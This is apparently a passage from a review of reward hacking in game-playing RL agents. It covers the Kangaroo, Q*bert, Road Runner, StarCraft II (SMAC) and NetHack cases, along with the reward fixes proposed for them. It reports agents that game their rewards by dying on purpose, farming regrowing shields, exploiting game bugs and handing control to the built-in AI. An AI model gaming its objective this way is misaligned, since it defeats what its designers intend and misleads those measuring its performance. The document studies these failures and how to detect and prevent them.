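On a single floor, the added reward passes the loop test because the kangaroo loses on the way back whatever she gained on the way out. Discounting makes the later loss count slightly less, but pacing back and forth is still worth less than walking forward once and staying there.

A loop across two floors can fail the test because the sign of the sideways reward changes from one floor to the next. Suppose the kangaroo walks 100 pixels right on the bottom floor, climbs a ladder, walks 100 pixels left, and finds another way down to where she started. The climb and descent cancel out and each walk earns 100, so every circuit earns 200. If the only way down is the ladder she came up, she has to walk back to it and loses what she gained. So whether an agent can farm this reward depends on where the ladders and gaps are. The guided agents completed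 the level, so they evidently didn't get caught in such a circuit, but the same code could fail on a different map.

Crashes also let the agent earn the reward for the same climb more than once. The code gives zero reward after a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for returning to the bottom and can repeat the climb with its next life. Having only three lives limits the gain, but agents in other games have learned to die on purpose for similar reasons.

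Delfosse and colleagues saw an agent exploit one of their added rewards in the game Skiing. They wanted the skier to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on the horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stand still between the flags, even though the game takes away points for every second. After they added a reward for downhill speed, the guided agents averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 for the unguided agents and −4,336 for the human baseline.

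The Skiing reward, as the appendix gives it, was for being in a good position, so a skier could collect it at every step by standing in the right place. In Kangaroo, the agent gets its reward for moving towards a good position and collects nothing while standing still.

### Newer agents in the same games

More training and direct access to object positions don't seem to have solved the problem. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) gave agents the positions of objects in Kangaroo and trained them for 200 million frames, ten times as long as the SCoBots. They compared their own method, NEXUS, with PPO and with PQN, a recent form of Q-learning that plays many copies of a game in parallel. The PPO and PQN agents still concentrated mostly on handling threats. The paper describes Kangaroo as known for reward hacking, with agents that may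 only box monkeys or catch falling apples.

NEXUS divides the game into skills, such as moving up, collecting fruit and handling threats, and trains a separate network for each skill with its own reward. A higher-level policy selects which skill to use at each moment. A language model drafts the skills and their rewards from the game's manual, and people check and adjust the result. The NEXUS agents learned to move up and collect fruit reliably. They progressed farther through the level than the other agents, and their game scores were comparable or higher in most cases.

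Ordinary agents stay at the bottom in Kangaroo, but Emunds and colleagues report that the NEXUS agents as a group got farther up. In one version of NEXUS, the higher-level policy learns only from the game's score, with no rules for when to climb. The score may therefore be enough to make an agent climb once it knows how, which would support the view of Toromanoff and colleagues that exploration is the main obstacle in the game. This evidence is only suggestive, because the agents also learned from skill rewards that people had checked and adjusted.

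Emunds and colleagues then removed all the threats and tested the trained agents again. A person would find this version easier, since nothing blocks the kangaroo's way to her joey. The ordinary agents still made little progress. They had learned to deal with monkeys, and removing the monkeys neither taught them to climb nor gave them a reason to. An agent trained without monkeys might do better, but this experiment didn't include one.

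Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch to run on graphics processors, and found that agents discover the same shortcuts in the new versions as in the originals, with Kangaroo and Bank Heist as examples. The shortcuts therefore seem to come from the rules and scoring, which the rewrite copied, and not from a quirk of the old software. Their agents used clipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, both of which reduce the value of a distant rescue.

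The rewrite makes it much easier to test a redesign. HackAtari, an earlier tool from the same group, edits the memory of the original games and can, for example, stop monkeys from appearing. *JAXtari* can also move the ladders, turn bonuses into penalties, or penalise the agent for punching. PPO agents can complete 100 million steps in under an hour on a single processor, so a designer could compare several rewards in a day.

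Penalizing punches would be the most direct way to stop the agent from farming rewards for them, but it would also penalize the agent for defending itself on the way up. The guided SCoBots completed the level with the reward for punching still in place, so a penalty may not be needed. Their reward hard-codes the correct direction for each floor, so moving the ladders would be a more informative test. If a ladder moved to the other end of a floor, the code would reward the kangaroo for walking away from it.

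## Q*bert and Road Runner: losing lives to score more

In Q*bert and Road Runner, agents have learned to die on purpose, unlike the monkey-punching agent in Kangaroo, which eventually loses its lives but gains nothing by losing them. Atari games don't usually deduct points for a lost life, so an agent that dies gives up only the points it would have scored with that life. It can therefore score more by dying if staying alive is likely to earn it few points.

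### The jump that kills Coily

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube they land on. The round ends when every cube has the right colour. A snake called Coily chases the player. The intended way to get rid of him is to wait until he is close and hop onto a flying disc beside the pyramid, so that he leaps after the player and falls. Hopping off the edge where there is no disc costs a life.

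One of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained did this without the disc. It gathered some points at the start, then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until Coily was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed and died too, and the agent kept repeating the cycle. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life each time but gets enough points for killing Coily to gain another.

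This explanation doesn't fit the published rules. The game's manual (Parker Brothers, 1983) lists 25 points for changing a cube, 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid and 3,100 for completing a round. The player starts with four lives and gets another after the first five rounds, then one for every four rounds after that. Players don't earn lives by scoring points, so an agent that never leaves the first pyramid can't gain any. If the agent lost a life with each jump, it could kill Coily four times for 2,000 points before the game ended, less than the bonus for completing one round.

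The agent can keep gaining points from the loop because the jump doesn't lose it a life. The Atari Compendium, a reference website on Atari games, lists a bug in this version that lets a player jump off the right side of the pyramid's top without losing a life if Coily is close behind. According to the site, a player can use this bug to take the score past 100,000, where the counter rolls over, without leaving the first pyramid. The agent found a similar jump to the left. In a forum discussion started by mckafka99 (2018), another player describes a jump of this kind and says it works every time.

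Each cycle adds 500 points and leaves the agent with as many lives as before. If a cycle took 20 seconds (an invented figure), the agent could make 83 kills, worth 41,500 points, within the 25,000-step episode limit, which is about 28 minutes of play. An agent playing normally would have to complete roughly a dozen rounds to match that. By then it would be at the end of the third level, where the enemies are faster and more frequent and a second hop on a finished cube changes it back. A skilled player might still score more by playing normally, but an agent that usually dies within a few rounds would not.

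Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the full score, so killing Coily was worth as much as changing 20 cubes. Clipping the rewards might have prevented this loop, because a kill would have counted for no more than changing one cube, which takes a single hop. The agent would then have had good reason to finish the pyramid and move on to a new one.

### The blinking pyramid

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found an unrelated exploit in Q*bert. The agent completes the first round and then hops from cube to cube, seemingly at random. For reasons they could not identify, the game doesn't advance to the second round. The cubes start to blink, and the agent gains close to a million points before the time limit. The same network triggered the exploit in only 8 of 30 evaluation runs and scored poorly in the rest, which probably explains why their highest-scoring agent averaged 263,242 points with a standard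 deviation of 433,050.

The Atari Compendium reports that the exact sequence of moves doesn't work on a real console unless the player pauses briefly before the first hop after completing the round. A player in the forum discussion says he reproduced it this way on his own console.

The agent can use this bug without killing anything or losing a life, so changing the reward for kills or deaths would make no difference. A designer would have to fix the game or end the episode when the round is complete. The Coily jump is harder to classify because luring Coily to his death is intended play and the game scores it as written, but a bug removes the penalty for doing it by suicide.

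### Repeating level 1 in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls the cartoon bird and scores by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote, who constantly chases it. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) notes that agents typically reach superhuman scores with an exploit that differs greatly from human play, but doesn't describe it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the exploit and cites a 2016 paper by Bellemare and colleagues for its discovery.

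In Road Runner, the main way to die is to touch the Coyote, which is easy to avoid on level 1 by running away. The agent instead learns to get itself killed at a precise moment, and the game then makes it repeat part of the level. It earns more points there than it would on level 2, because agents take a long time to master that level.

If these deaths use up lives in the normal way, the agent has to choose which level to use each life on. Suppose it scores 5,000 points by using a life to repeat part of level 1, but only 2,000 by using it on level 2, where it soon dies (both figures are invented). Dying on level 1 then gains it 3,000 points. If it could learn to score 8,000 on level 2, dying early would instead lose it 3,000. But it gets little practice on level 2 as long as it keeps dying on level 1. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum in which a human player would never get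 stuck.

Hester and colleagues' work also bears on OpenAI's suggestion that demonstrations might have kept the CoastRunners boat in the race. They first trained their agent only on recordings of human play, then kept the recordings in its training data while it learned from the score. The agent beat the best human score on Road Runner, 20,200, and after 36 million steps it performed about as well as a comparison agent without recordings. They don't say whether it died on purpose, but if the comparison agent used the exploit, the agent with recordings probably did too. Road Runner had the fewest recordings of any game they tested, so this is a weak test of demonstrations. Still, the recordings seem to have given the agent a head start without keeping it close to human play.

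### What a death costs

Researchers usually discourage dying either by ending the training episode when the agent loses its first life or by subtracting a penalty from its reward at each death. To compare the two methods, suppose someone fixes the bug in Q*bert, so that the jump earns 500 points and loses a life. Suppose also that the agent could otherwise earn 25 points every 10 steps by changing a cube's color, that a death interrupts play for 30 steps, and that the agent has enough lives left that the end of the game doesn't matter. These timings are invented, and the example ignores the bonus for completing a round.

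If a death costs the agent C points, the suicidal jump is worthwhile whenever C is less than 500. In an ordinary fight, the agent earns the 500 points only if it survives. If its chance of dying is q, fighting is worthwhile when (1 − q) × 500 is greater than qC, which means

q < 500 / (500 + C).

| Rule in training | γ | Cost of a death | Is the suicidal jump worthwhile? | Highest risk of death worth taking in a fight |
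|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode continues | 0.99 | 62 | yes | 89% |
| Episode continues | 0.999 | 74 | yes | 87% |
| Episode ends at first lost life | 0.99 | 236 | yes | 68% |
| Episode ends at first lost life | 0.999 | 2,486 | no | 17% |
| Episode continues, fine of 500 | 0.99 | 562 | no | 47% |
| Episode continues, fine of 15,000 | 0.99 | 15,062 | no | 3% |

If the episode continues after a death, the agent loses only about two seconds of play. A higher discount factor barely changes this loss, because the agent soon returns to earning points at the same rate.

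### Ending the episode at the first lost life

If the learning program treats each lost life as the end of an episode, rewards after the death don't count towards the agent's return, so an agent that dies loses all the reward it could have expected by staying alive. The game itself doesn't have to restart. Saunders and colleagues trained one of their agents this way while the game carried on with the next life.

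In the repaired game, this is enough to prevent the jump at γ = 0.999 but not at 0.99, where all the cubes the agent could ever change are worth only 236 points. The rule should work better in Road Runner, where the points come after the death. The repeated part of level 1 would belong to a new episode, so the agent would gain nothing by dying to reach it and would do better to score even a few points on level 2.

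However, the rule might not have stopped the original jump in Q*bert. Training programs commonly detect a death by checking whether the number of lives has fallen. If the bug leaves that number unchanged, the episode continues and the agent can keep jumping. A penalty triggered by the same check would fail too.

Ending the episode also makes the agent more cautious about fights the designer may want it to enter. At γ = 0.999, it should refuse any fight with more than a 17% chance of death, even with several lives in reserve. In a full game it could take much more risk, because it would be back in play two seconds later. An agent trained this way and then tested on full games may therefore avoid enemies it ought to attack.

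### Fining each death

A fine lets the designer directly set how many points the agent loses by dying. The fine must exceed what the agent gains by dying, which is about 440 points in the repaired game at γ = 0.99 and 3,000 in the Road Runner example. A fine of 500 prevents the suicidal jump but still leaves a fight worthwhile when the chance of dying is nearly 50%. A fine of 15,000 also prevents the jump, but it discourages almost any risky fight. The best fine is therefore slightly larger than the gain from dying. The designer may not know that gain in advance, and in Road Runner it shrinks as the agent gets better at level 2.

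Saunders and colleagues avoided this calculation by choosing a very large penalty. They wanted an agent that never died on level 1, so they set the penalty for each death there 15,000 above the best return any of their agents had achieved. No later reward could then justify a death. The agent died far less often than one without the penalty, but its death rate didn't appear to be falling to zero. It sometimes got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly, despite the large negative rewards. The researchers also trained a program to block fatal moves, which greatly reduced deaths but didn't eliminate them.

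They investigated the cause in Pong by fining the agent for moving its paddle into a zone near the bottom of the screen. Once the agent learns to avoid the zone, it rarely incurs the fine, and further training can overwrite what it learned. A trained agent still tried to enter the zone about once in 80 episodes, but it never tried when they stopped its training and removed the randomness from its choices. A fine that should be large enough to deter the agent can therefore still fail because the network forgets it.

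Clipping also limits the penalty for a death to the size of the reward for one small prize. Saunders and colleagues had this problem in Space Invaders, where they trained their agent on clipped rewards and could not make the penalty larger than the return.

Heavy penalties may also stop an agent from learning to fight. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents learn to do nothing in Pitfall and Tennis, where random play loses far more points than it gains. In Tennis, they don't serve. A large penalty for dying could have the same effect in any game where an untrained agent often dies before it scores, because the agent would start avoiding enemies before it had learned how to beat them.

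### The objection to giving agents information about lives

Toromanoff and colleagues object to ending training episodes at the first lost life because this gives the agent knowledge about the particular game, so comparing it with agents that lack that knowledge is unfair. Several well-known agents, including Rainbow, were trained this way and then tested on full games. Toromanoff and colleagues propose rules that forbid ending episodes at a lost life in both training and testing.

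They retrained Rainbow without the information about lives, and its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61% on their world-record scale. But they also made the game repeat some actions at random and gave the agent all 18 joystick actions, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing that information.

Withholding that information has a practical drawback. In many games, the player has to press the fire button to continue after losing a life, and an agent that hasn't learned this can sit idle for a long time and fill its training data with useless steps. Toromanoff and colleagues acknowledge that their rule probably makes this worse, but they think a general agent should learn to press the button.

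Their objection is persuasive for a benchmark that compares general learning methods. It matters much less to a designer who wants an agent to play one game properly and has no reason to withhold what the game shows on screen. But the benchmark rule keeps the penalty for dying small, as in the first two rows of the table, so agents can still raise their score by dying. A researcher who follows the rule could check for this by recording where the agent loses lives and how much it scores immediately afterwards.

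## StarCraft II: damaging enemies whose shields grow back

The Q\*bert agent gained points by letting its own character die. Agents in StarCraft II learned to gain points by keeping their enemies alive.

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark that uses only the fighting to test teams of agents that have to cooperate. Each of its 22 scenarios is a short battle between two armies. On one side, a separate agent controls each unit, sees only what is near that unit, and shares a single team reward with the other agents. The game's built-in AI, a set of handwritten rules, controls the other side. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

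### What SMAC rewards

SMAC's designers want the agents to win as many battles as possible. One option rewards only this, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The default is a denser reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses the benchmark, lists 10 for each kill and 200 for a victory, in addition to the reward for damage. Users can also deduct reward for damage and deaths on the agents' own side. They can scale every term by the same number too, but this doesn't change which behaviour earns the most.

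The trouble came from the Protoss, one of the game's three races. All Protoss units have shields, which absorb damage before the unit loses hit points. If nothing damages the unit for a while, its shields grow back, but its lost hit points don't.

Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the reward for damage counted lost shield points as well as lost hit points. The agents learned to exploit this by letting a Protoss unit recover its shields when they could have killed it, then damaging it again and repeating the cycle.

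### One Zealot, killed now or later

A Zealot, the basic Protoss foot soldier, has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Suppose one undamaged Zealot is the last enemy in a battle, and each point of damage gives a reward of 1. Killing it gives 150 for damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the victory, for a total of 360. If the agents instead strip its shields and let them grow back, they get another 50 each time.

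The table compares the default reward with three possible replacements, all without discounting. One rewards damage to hit points but not to shields, another deducts a point for every shield point that grows back, and the last is SMAC's own option of rewarding only the result.

| What the agents do | Default reward | Hit-point damage only | Regrowth deducted | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the Zealot at once | 360 | 310 | 360 | +1 |
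| Let its shields recover three times, then kill it | 510 | 310 | 360 | +1 |
| Strip its shields eight times and run out of time | 400 | 0 | 50 | −1 |

Under the default reward, a team that strips the shields eight times and loses the battle earns more than a team that wins immediately. A team would earn even more by farming the shields for most of the battle and killing the Zealot just before time runs out. The victory bonus therefore encourages the agents to win eventually, but not quickly.

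Discounting gives the agents a reason to hurry. If they strip the shields now and kill the Zealot once it has recovered, they get 50 now but have to wait for the 360. At γ = 0.99, the extra 50 makes up for the delay only if the shields recover fully within 14 steps. At γ = 0.999, the limit is 149 steps. But this calculation assumes the agents have nothing to do in the meantime. With several enemies on the field, they can shoot one while another recovers, so they lose less by waiting.

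### A team that stops winning

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports what looks like the same exploit in the released benchmark. Agents trained with a method called MA-Trace mastered all but one of the 14 SMAC scenarios tested. In that scenario, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which have to get close to attack. The Stalkers are meant to kite the Zealots, shooting while the Zealots are far away and running when they come near.

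After brief training, the agents won almost every battle. Then their average return rose quickly, while their win rate fell and became unstable. The paper concludes that the agents had learned to earn more reward by keeping the Zealots alive.

This is unusually clear evidence that farming earned more reward than winning. The Stalkers had already learned to win before they switched to farming, so better exploration would not have helped. They switched at γ = 0.99, which shows that discounting was not enough to prevent farming in the benchmark.

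Kiting may have made farming easy to discover. A team that keeps running away already gives the Zealots time to regrow their shields, so to farm, it only has to switch targets before a weakened Zealot dies. The unstable win rate would also make sense if the agents were trying to farm before winning. The observations that Samvelyan and colleagues list for each agent don't include the time remaining, so a team could easily wait too long to kill the Zealots.

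Agents that Samvelyan and colleagues trained with QMIX, a form of Q-learning for teams, also struggled in this scenario. Their median win rate was 95% against four Zealots but only 31% against five, even though they sometimes kited better against five. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that the longer battles made it harder to learn which actions had led to which rewards. Shield farming could produce the same pattern, and win rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

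Shield farming lowers the win rate, which Samvelyan and colleagues made SMAC's main measure of performance, so the problem shows up as a worse published result. In Atari research, where the game score usually serves as both the reward and the measure of success, farming tends to improve the published result.

The win rate also helps to identify behaviour that looks strange but is sound play. In another scenario, the agents control six Zealots against 24 Zerglings, which are small, fast attackers. The designers expected the Zealots to block a narrow passage. The MA-Trace agents instead hid most of their force in a corner and sacrificed one or two units on the far side of the map to draw most of the Zerglings away. The hidden group then attacked the surviving Zerglings from behind. A designer who saw only the units waiting in the corner might suspect camping, even though the team was winning.

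### What the patch changed

Dharna and colleagues say that the shield exploit was patched, but they don't explain how. Evidence from MA-Trace suggests that the patch either wasn't in the version used in 2021 or didn't remove the incentive.

The default reward probably counts damage to shields. In the original paper, Samvelyan and colleagues describe it as based on "hit-point damage", which could mean that damage to shields no longer counted. But if that were so, the MA-Trace agents could not have gained anything by letting shields recover.

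Researchers can adjust the reward in SMAC's settings, but Samvelyan and colleagues strongly discourage tuning it separately for each scenario. That is sensible in a benchmark, since otherwise a better result might come from a better reward instead of a better learning method. It also means that a fix to the reward should work for every scenario, including those without Protoss units.

### Three ways to change the reward

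Rewarding only damage to hit points removes the reward for stripping shields, so the agents gain nothing when the shields return. But they then have to do 50 points of unrewarded damage to a Zealot before they get any reward, and they have to start again if it escapes and its shields recover. An untrained team that often hits its enemies but rarely breaks through their shields would learn little from this reward. The problem is worse against Stalkers, which have 80 shield points and 80 hit points, so half of the damage needed to kill one would go unrewarded.

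Agents could also farm this reward in two other SMAC scenarios, where the enemy army includes a Medivac, an aircraft that heals other units. The agents could wound a soldier, let the Medivac heal him and wound him again, earning reward for the same hit points each time. The Medivac needs energy to heal, which would limit this farming but not prevent it.

Deducting reward when shields grow back deals with both loops, provided that the deduction also covers healed hit points. A full cycle of damage and recovery then adds up to zero, so it passes the check on loops. Discounting doesn't bring the farm back in this example. Suppose the shields take T steps to recover, and the agents kill the Zealot as soon as they have. They receive 50 at the start, lose 50 after T steps and gain 360 at the same moment, for a total of

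50 + 310γᵀ.

This is always less than the 360 they would get by killing the Zealot at once. The rule is a simple case of potential-based shaping, for which Ng and colleagues proved a general theorem.

A team that damages the Zealot without killing it still keeps some reward (50 in the table's last row), so untrained agents learn that hitting enemies is useful. However, agents lose reward whenever they retreat and let an enemy recover, even if retreating is the right tactic. They can regain it by attacking again, but early in training they might learn to avoid retreating before they discover its benefits.

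The deduction is easy to program but also easy to undo by accident. A program can add up an enemy's hit points and shields before and after each step and use the decrease as the agents' reward. Regrowth then counts as negative damage, so the program deducts it automatically. But the programmer may also want to keep rewards from falling below zero. If the program replaces negative rewards with zero, the agents again receive 50 per cycle. If it drops the minus sign instead, they receive 50 for stripping the shields and another 50 for letting them grow back, twice as much as they would without any deduction.

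If the reward depends only on whether agents win or lose, they can't farm it by repeatedly damaging enemies. But *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls learning from wins and losses alone "prohibitively hard" in most SMAC scenarios.

One compromise between rewarding all damage and rewarding only the result is to give reward only when a unit on either side dies or the battle ends. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents in a version of SMAC that does this. Dead units don't return until the next battle, so agents can't farm kills as they can in games with spawn points. However, agents still learn nothing from attacking until they kill a unit, which may take a long time against Zealots.

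For a benchmark, deducting regrowth seems the best of these options, because it needs no special rules for each race and keeps the frequent reward that makes SMAC learnable. However, none of these sources compares the options experimentally, so it isn't known how much the deductions would slow learning.

### Making the farm unprofitable

A designer can also leave the loop in place and adjust the numbers until agents no longer benefit from it. MAgent2, a collection of games for large groups of agents, includes a battle in which every agent has 10 hit points, loses 2 when hit, and recovers 0.1 per turn. According to Farama's documentation, this makes it best to kill an opponent quickly.

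The default rewards are 0.2 for attacking an opponent, −0.1 for making any attack and −0.005 for each turn. An opponent needs 20 turns to recover from a hit. An agent that hits the same opponent once every 20 turns gains 0.2 for the hit but loses 0.1 for the attack and 0.1 for the 20 turns, so its net reward is zero.

The penalties no longer cancel the reward if the agent alternates between two opponents, because it can then land two hits in the same 20 turns. It gains 0.4 and loses 0.2 for the attacks and 0.1 for the time, for a net gain of 0.1 per round. Doubling the speed of recovery would have a similar effect. Deducting reward for recovered hit points would avoid this problem because the deduction grows with the number of opponents and the speed at which they recover.

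### Agents that let the game fight for them

SMAC also produced a case of reward hacking without any reward for damage. Jakob Foerster, another of its designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team had trained agents without reward shaping. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the simulator let them control their units. Control then passed to StarCraft II's built-in AI, which fought the battle for them.

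The built-in AI was a good substitute for an untrained team. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the software SMAC uses to connect agents to the game, describes the built-in AI as playing far better than random. If this AI controls two equal armies, each should win about half the time. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a team that hands control to the AI would then average about 0, while an untrained team that loses every battle gets −1.

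Whether agents still benefit from handing over control depends on how well they can learn to fight. In the easiest SMAC scenario, with three Marines on each side, the QMIX agents reached a median win rate of 100%, so a team that learned to fight this well would do worse by handing over control. But with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, the QMIX agents won only 16% of battles after 10 million steps, and agents trained with two other methods had a median win rate of zero. In that scenario, a team that ran away and let the built-in AI fight would probably have won more often than any of them.

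The designers fixed this by changing how the simulator handled the boundary, so that the built-in AI no longer took over and won battles for agents that ran away. Changing the reward instead would have been awkward. Rewarding damage and kills would not have helped, because the agents would also have been rewarded for the built-in AI's damage and kills. A penalty for leaving the area might have worked if it outweighed the extra victories.

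The released benchmark also limits what the agents' units do without orders. In the ordinary game, an idle unit fights back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the agents' units with copies that don't respond automatically, and in *SMAC*, the public code, WhiRL tells designers of new maps to use these units too. The stated purpose is to make agents discover tactics themselves. The change also removes a milder version of the same shortcut, in which agents do nothing and earn reward from their units' automatic reactions.

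It isn't clear which exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues write in one place that the agents handed over control after the patch for shield farming. Foerster says this happened in "the first experiments" without shaping, which could mean the earliest work on SMAC or the first attempts after the designers tried a shaped reward. We therefore can't conclude from this case that fixing one exploit led the agents to the other.

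The two exploits need different checks. Comparing the return with the win rate exposes shield farming, because the return rises while the win rate falls. When agents hand over control, both can rise, because the team is winning more battles. To catch this, a researcher has to watch the battles, as Foerster's team did, or record how many of the units' actions came from the agents.

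## NetHack: killing monsters on the first floors

In NetHack, an agent can raise its score by killing monsters near the entrance without getting any closer to winning. Researchers who began training agents on the full game in 2020 mostly used this score as both the reward and the measure of success. In SMAC, researchers could detect shield farming because the win rate fell, but the win rate couldn't reveal farming in NetHack because none of the agents came close to winning.

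NetHack, first released in 1987, is a text-based game that generates a new dungeon of more than 50 levels each time it is played. To win, which players call ascending, the player must carry the Amulet of Yendor out of the dungeon, get through five final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Dying ends the game for good. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) introduced NLE, software that lets agents play the complete game.

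### Why rewarding victory teaches nothing

A reward given only for winning NetHack is extremely sparse. Küttler and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that 863,918,816 simulated heroes died during the project. They report no wins, so this reward would have been zero in every game.

An agent would learn almost nothing about how to start a game even from a lucky win, because winning games often last hundreds of thousands of steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, which Küttler and colleagues used for the game's rewards in some of their agents, a reward 100,000 steps away keeps less than 10⁻⁴³ of its value. With γ = 0.9999, it keeps about 0.005%.

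The game's score arrives much sooner. Küttler and colleagues describe the full calculation as complex, but in outline it is

score = points for kills + points for depth reached + points for gold + points for learning what items do.

In the early game, most points come from killing monsters and descending to new levels. Descending can add points for only about 50 levels, and each new level is more dangerous than the last. But new monsters keep appearing, so an agent can keep raising its score by waiting for them and killing them, as long as it stays alive and fed.

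Küttler and colleagues also squeezed each reward r into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh(r/100). A reward of 20 points becomes 0.20 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 1.00, so a reward fifty times as large counts for only about five times as much. Like the clipping in Atari, this favours small, frequent rewards.

### The NetHack Challenge

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition held at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Over 144 days, 483 entrants made 631 submissions. Entrants could train an agent, write its rules by hand, or combine the two. The organisers ranked submissions by number of ascensions (wins), then median score, then mean score. No agent ascended, so the median score decided the ranking.

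The winner, AutoAscend, followed handwritten rules and had a median score of 5,300. RAPH, the best entry in the neural network track, had a median a little over a third of that. Hambro and colleagues consider 5,300 only just above a beginner's score. A player who wins the game scores at least 12,200, and 20,000 winning human games averaged 6.98 million.

About 1 in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries, one of the strongest types of character, reached dungeon level 10. But the depth records suggest that two of the top neural entries, including RAPH, kept their characters on the first level, apart from accidents such as falling through a hole. The causes of death fit this. Jackals and sewer rats were among the monsters that most often killed RAPH's characters, while dwarves and gnome lords most often killed those of the fourth-placed neural entry. Küttler and colleagues had found that gnome lords killed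 more of their agents as those agents learned to descend.

Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in the competition "learned to 'camp'" on the early levels. Hambro and colleagues instead describe staying there as an intentional restriction, and RAPH's design supports their account. Its neural network controlled the character only when a monster was nearby, and handwritten rules handled exploration, so any decision to stay on the first level would have come from those rules. At least in this case, the designers rather than the agent seem to have exploited the score.

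Agents trained directly on the score could behave quite differently. The monks that Küttler and colleagues trained this way reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. Hambro and colleagues report that the best neural entries had nearly five times the median score of the 2020 baseline. An entry could evidently score much higher while exploring much less of the dungeon, although better fighting and other improvements also raised scores.

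### How the ranking encouraged camping

The ranking rule gave teams a reason to keep their agents near the entrance even if descending would have earned more points on average. In an invented example, one agent stays near the entrance and scores 1,800 in every game. Another descends, dies with 800 points in 60% of its games, and scores 30,000 in the rest. The second agent has a mean score of 12,480 but ranks lower because its median is 800, which would stay the same even if its best games scored higher.

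The competition also rotated the starting characters, from sturdy Valkyries to weak tourists and healers. The easiest way for a team to raise its median score was to stop weak characters from dying early. Hambro and colleagues say that entrants focused heavily on their below-average characters, and that keeping an agent on the top levels protected these characters from dangerous monsters.

Some agents also quit their games once they had passed a certain score. The organisers limited the total time for running all the games, so continuing a long game that already had a good score used up time the agent needed for its other games. RAPH quit 46% of its games and the second-placed handwritten entry quit 44%. Quitting can't help an agent ascend, but it doesn't lower its median score if the current game is already safely above the median.

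A reinforcement learning agent normally maximises its average return, so training it on the score wouldn't have given it the incentive to protect the median. Teams could add that incentive through rules, extra rewards or the choice of which trained agent to submit. Kakao Brain, a team that trained its network from scratch, gave some characters their own rewards. Rangers earned extra for killing monsters with fired weapons, tourists for killing them with thrown objects, and wizards for killing them with spells. These rewards may have helped the characters survive, but they also made each kill worth more relative to descending.

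### Farming or preparation

Killing monsters near the entrance can be a sensible strategy rather than farming, because it raises the character's experience level and makes the character stronger. A weak character who descends at once is likely to die.

Even deliberate spawn farming can help an agent prepare to win. Küttler and colleagues describe BotHack, a handwritten program that spawned and killed large numbers of monsters called black puddings. This strengthened its character and produced items, which made late fights considerably easier. NetHack's developers later disabled the strategy with a patch. Someone who saw only the pudding stage might have classed BotHack with the kangaroo that boxes monkeys, but BotHack was preparing for those later fights.

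Küttler and colleagues note that NetHack spawns harder monsters as a character gains experience, and that some players put off levelling for this reason. Their agents that explored without seeking fights got about as deep into the dungeon as the agents trained on the score.

Food also limits how long a character can wait. Monster corpses provide a steady supply only if the character finds and kills enough edible monsters. Hambro and colleagues think that confining agents to the top levels probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because agents that didn't explore could run out of food. But AutoAscend did explore deeper levels, and in 32% of its games the character still died while unconscious from lack of food, so hunger alone doesn't prove that an agent was camping.

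The clearest sign of farming is that the agent never uses its strength to descend. By this standard, the entries that stayed on the first level and quit at a target score were mostly farming, even if staying there for a while was sensible for a tourist. AutoAscend's early fights look more like preparation, since its strong characters sometimes descended to level 10. To test a new agent, a researcher could record its experience level when it first descends in each game. Unlike a farming agent, which will stay no matter how strong it gets, a preparing agent should descend once it is strong enough.

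Hambro and colleagues acknowledge that many teams pursued score "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon". They suggest that future competitions might instead reward achievements along the way, as the Junethack tournament for human players does.

### Rewarding smaller tasks

Küttler and colleagues had already provided several narrower tasks. One gives 100 points for reaching the stairs down, and another gives 1,000 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere on levels five to nine. Others reward eating, collecting gold or uncovering new parts of the map. The table shows monks' average behavior in their last games after a billion steps of training on five of the rewards.

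| Reward in training | Game score | Dungeon level | Experience level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the Oracle | 24 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Eating | 36 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Collecting gold | 307 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Uncovering the map | 372 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Game score | 748 | 5.4 | 3.2 |

The agents rewarded for uncovering the map went almost exactly as deep as those rewarded for score but scored only half as much, so depth can't explain the difference. Most of it probably came from kills, since the agents rewarded for score had a higher experience level, though they may also have collected more gold.

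An agent can't farm the reward for uncovering the map in one place, because each square gives the reward only once. When the agent has seen the whole level, it has to find the stairs to earn more. Gold has a similar effect, because a level contains a limited amount that the agent can easily reach. Food is renewable, and the agents rewarded for eating stayed near the top of the dungeon. Staying there was fine for that task, but rewarding eating would be a poor way to train an agent to win.

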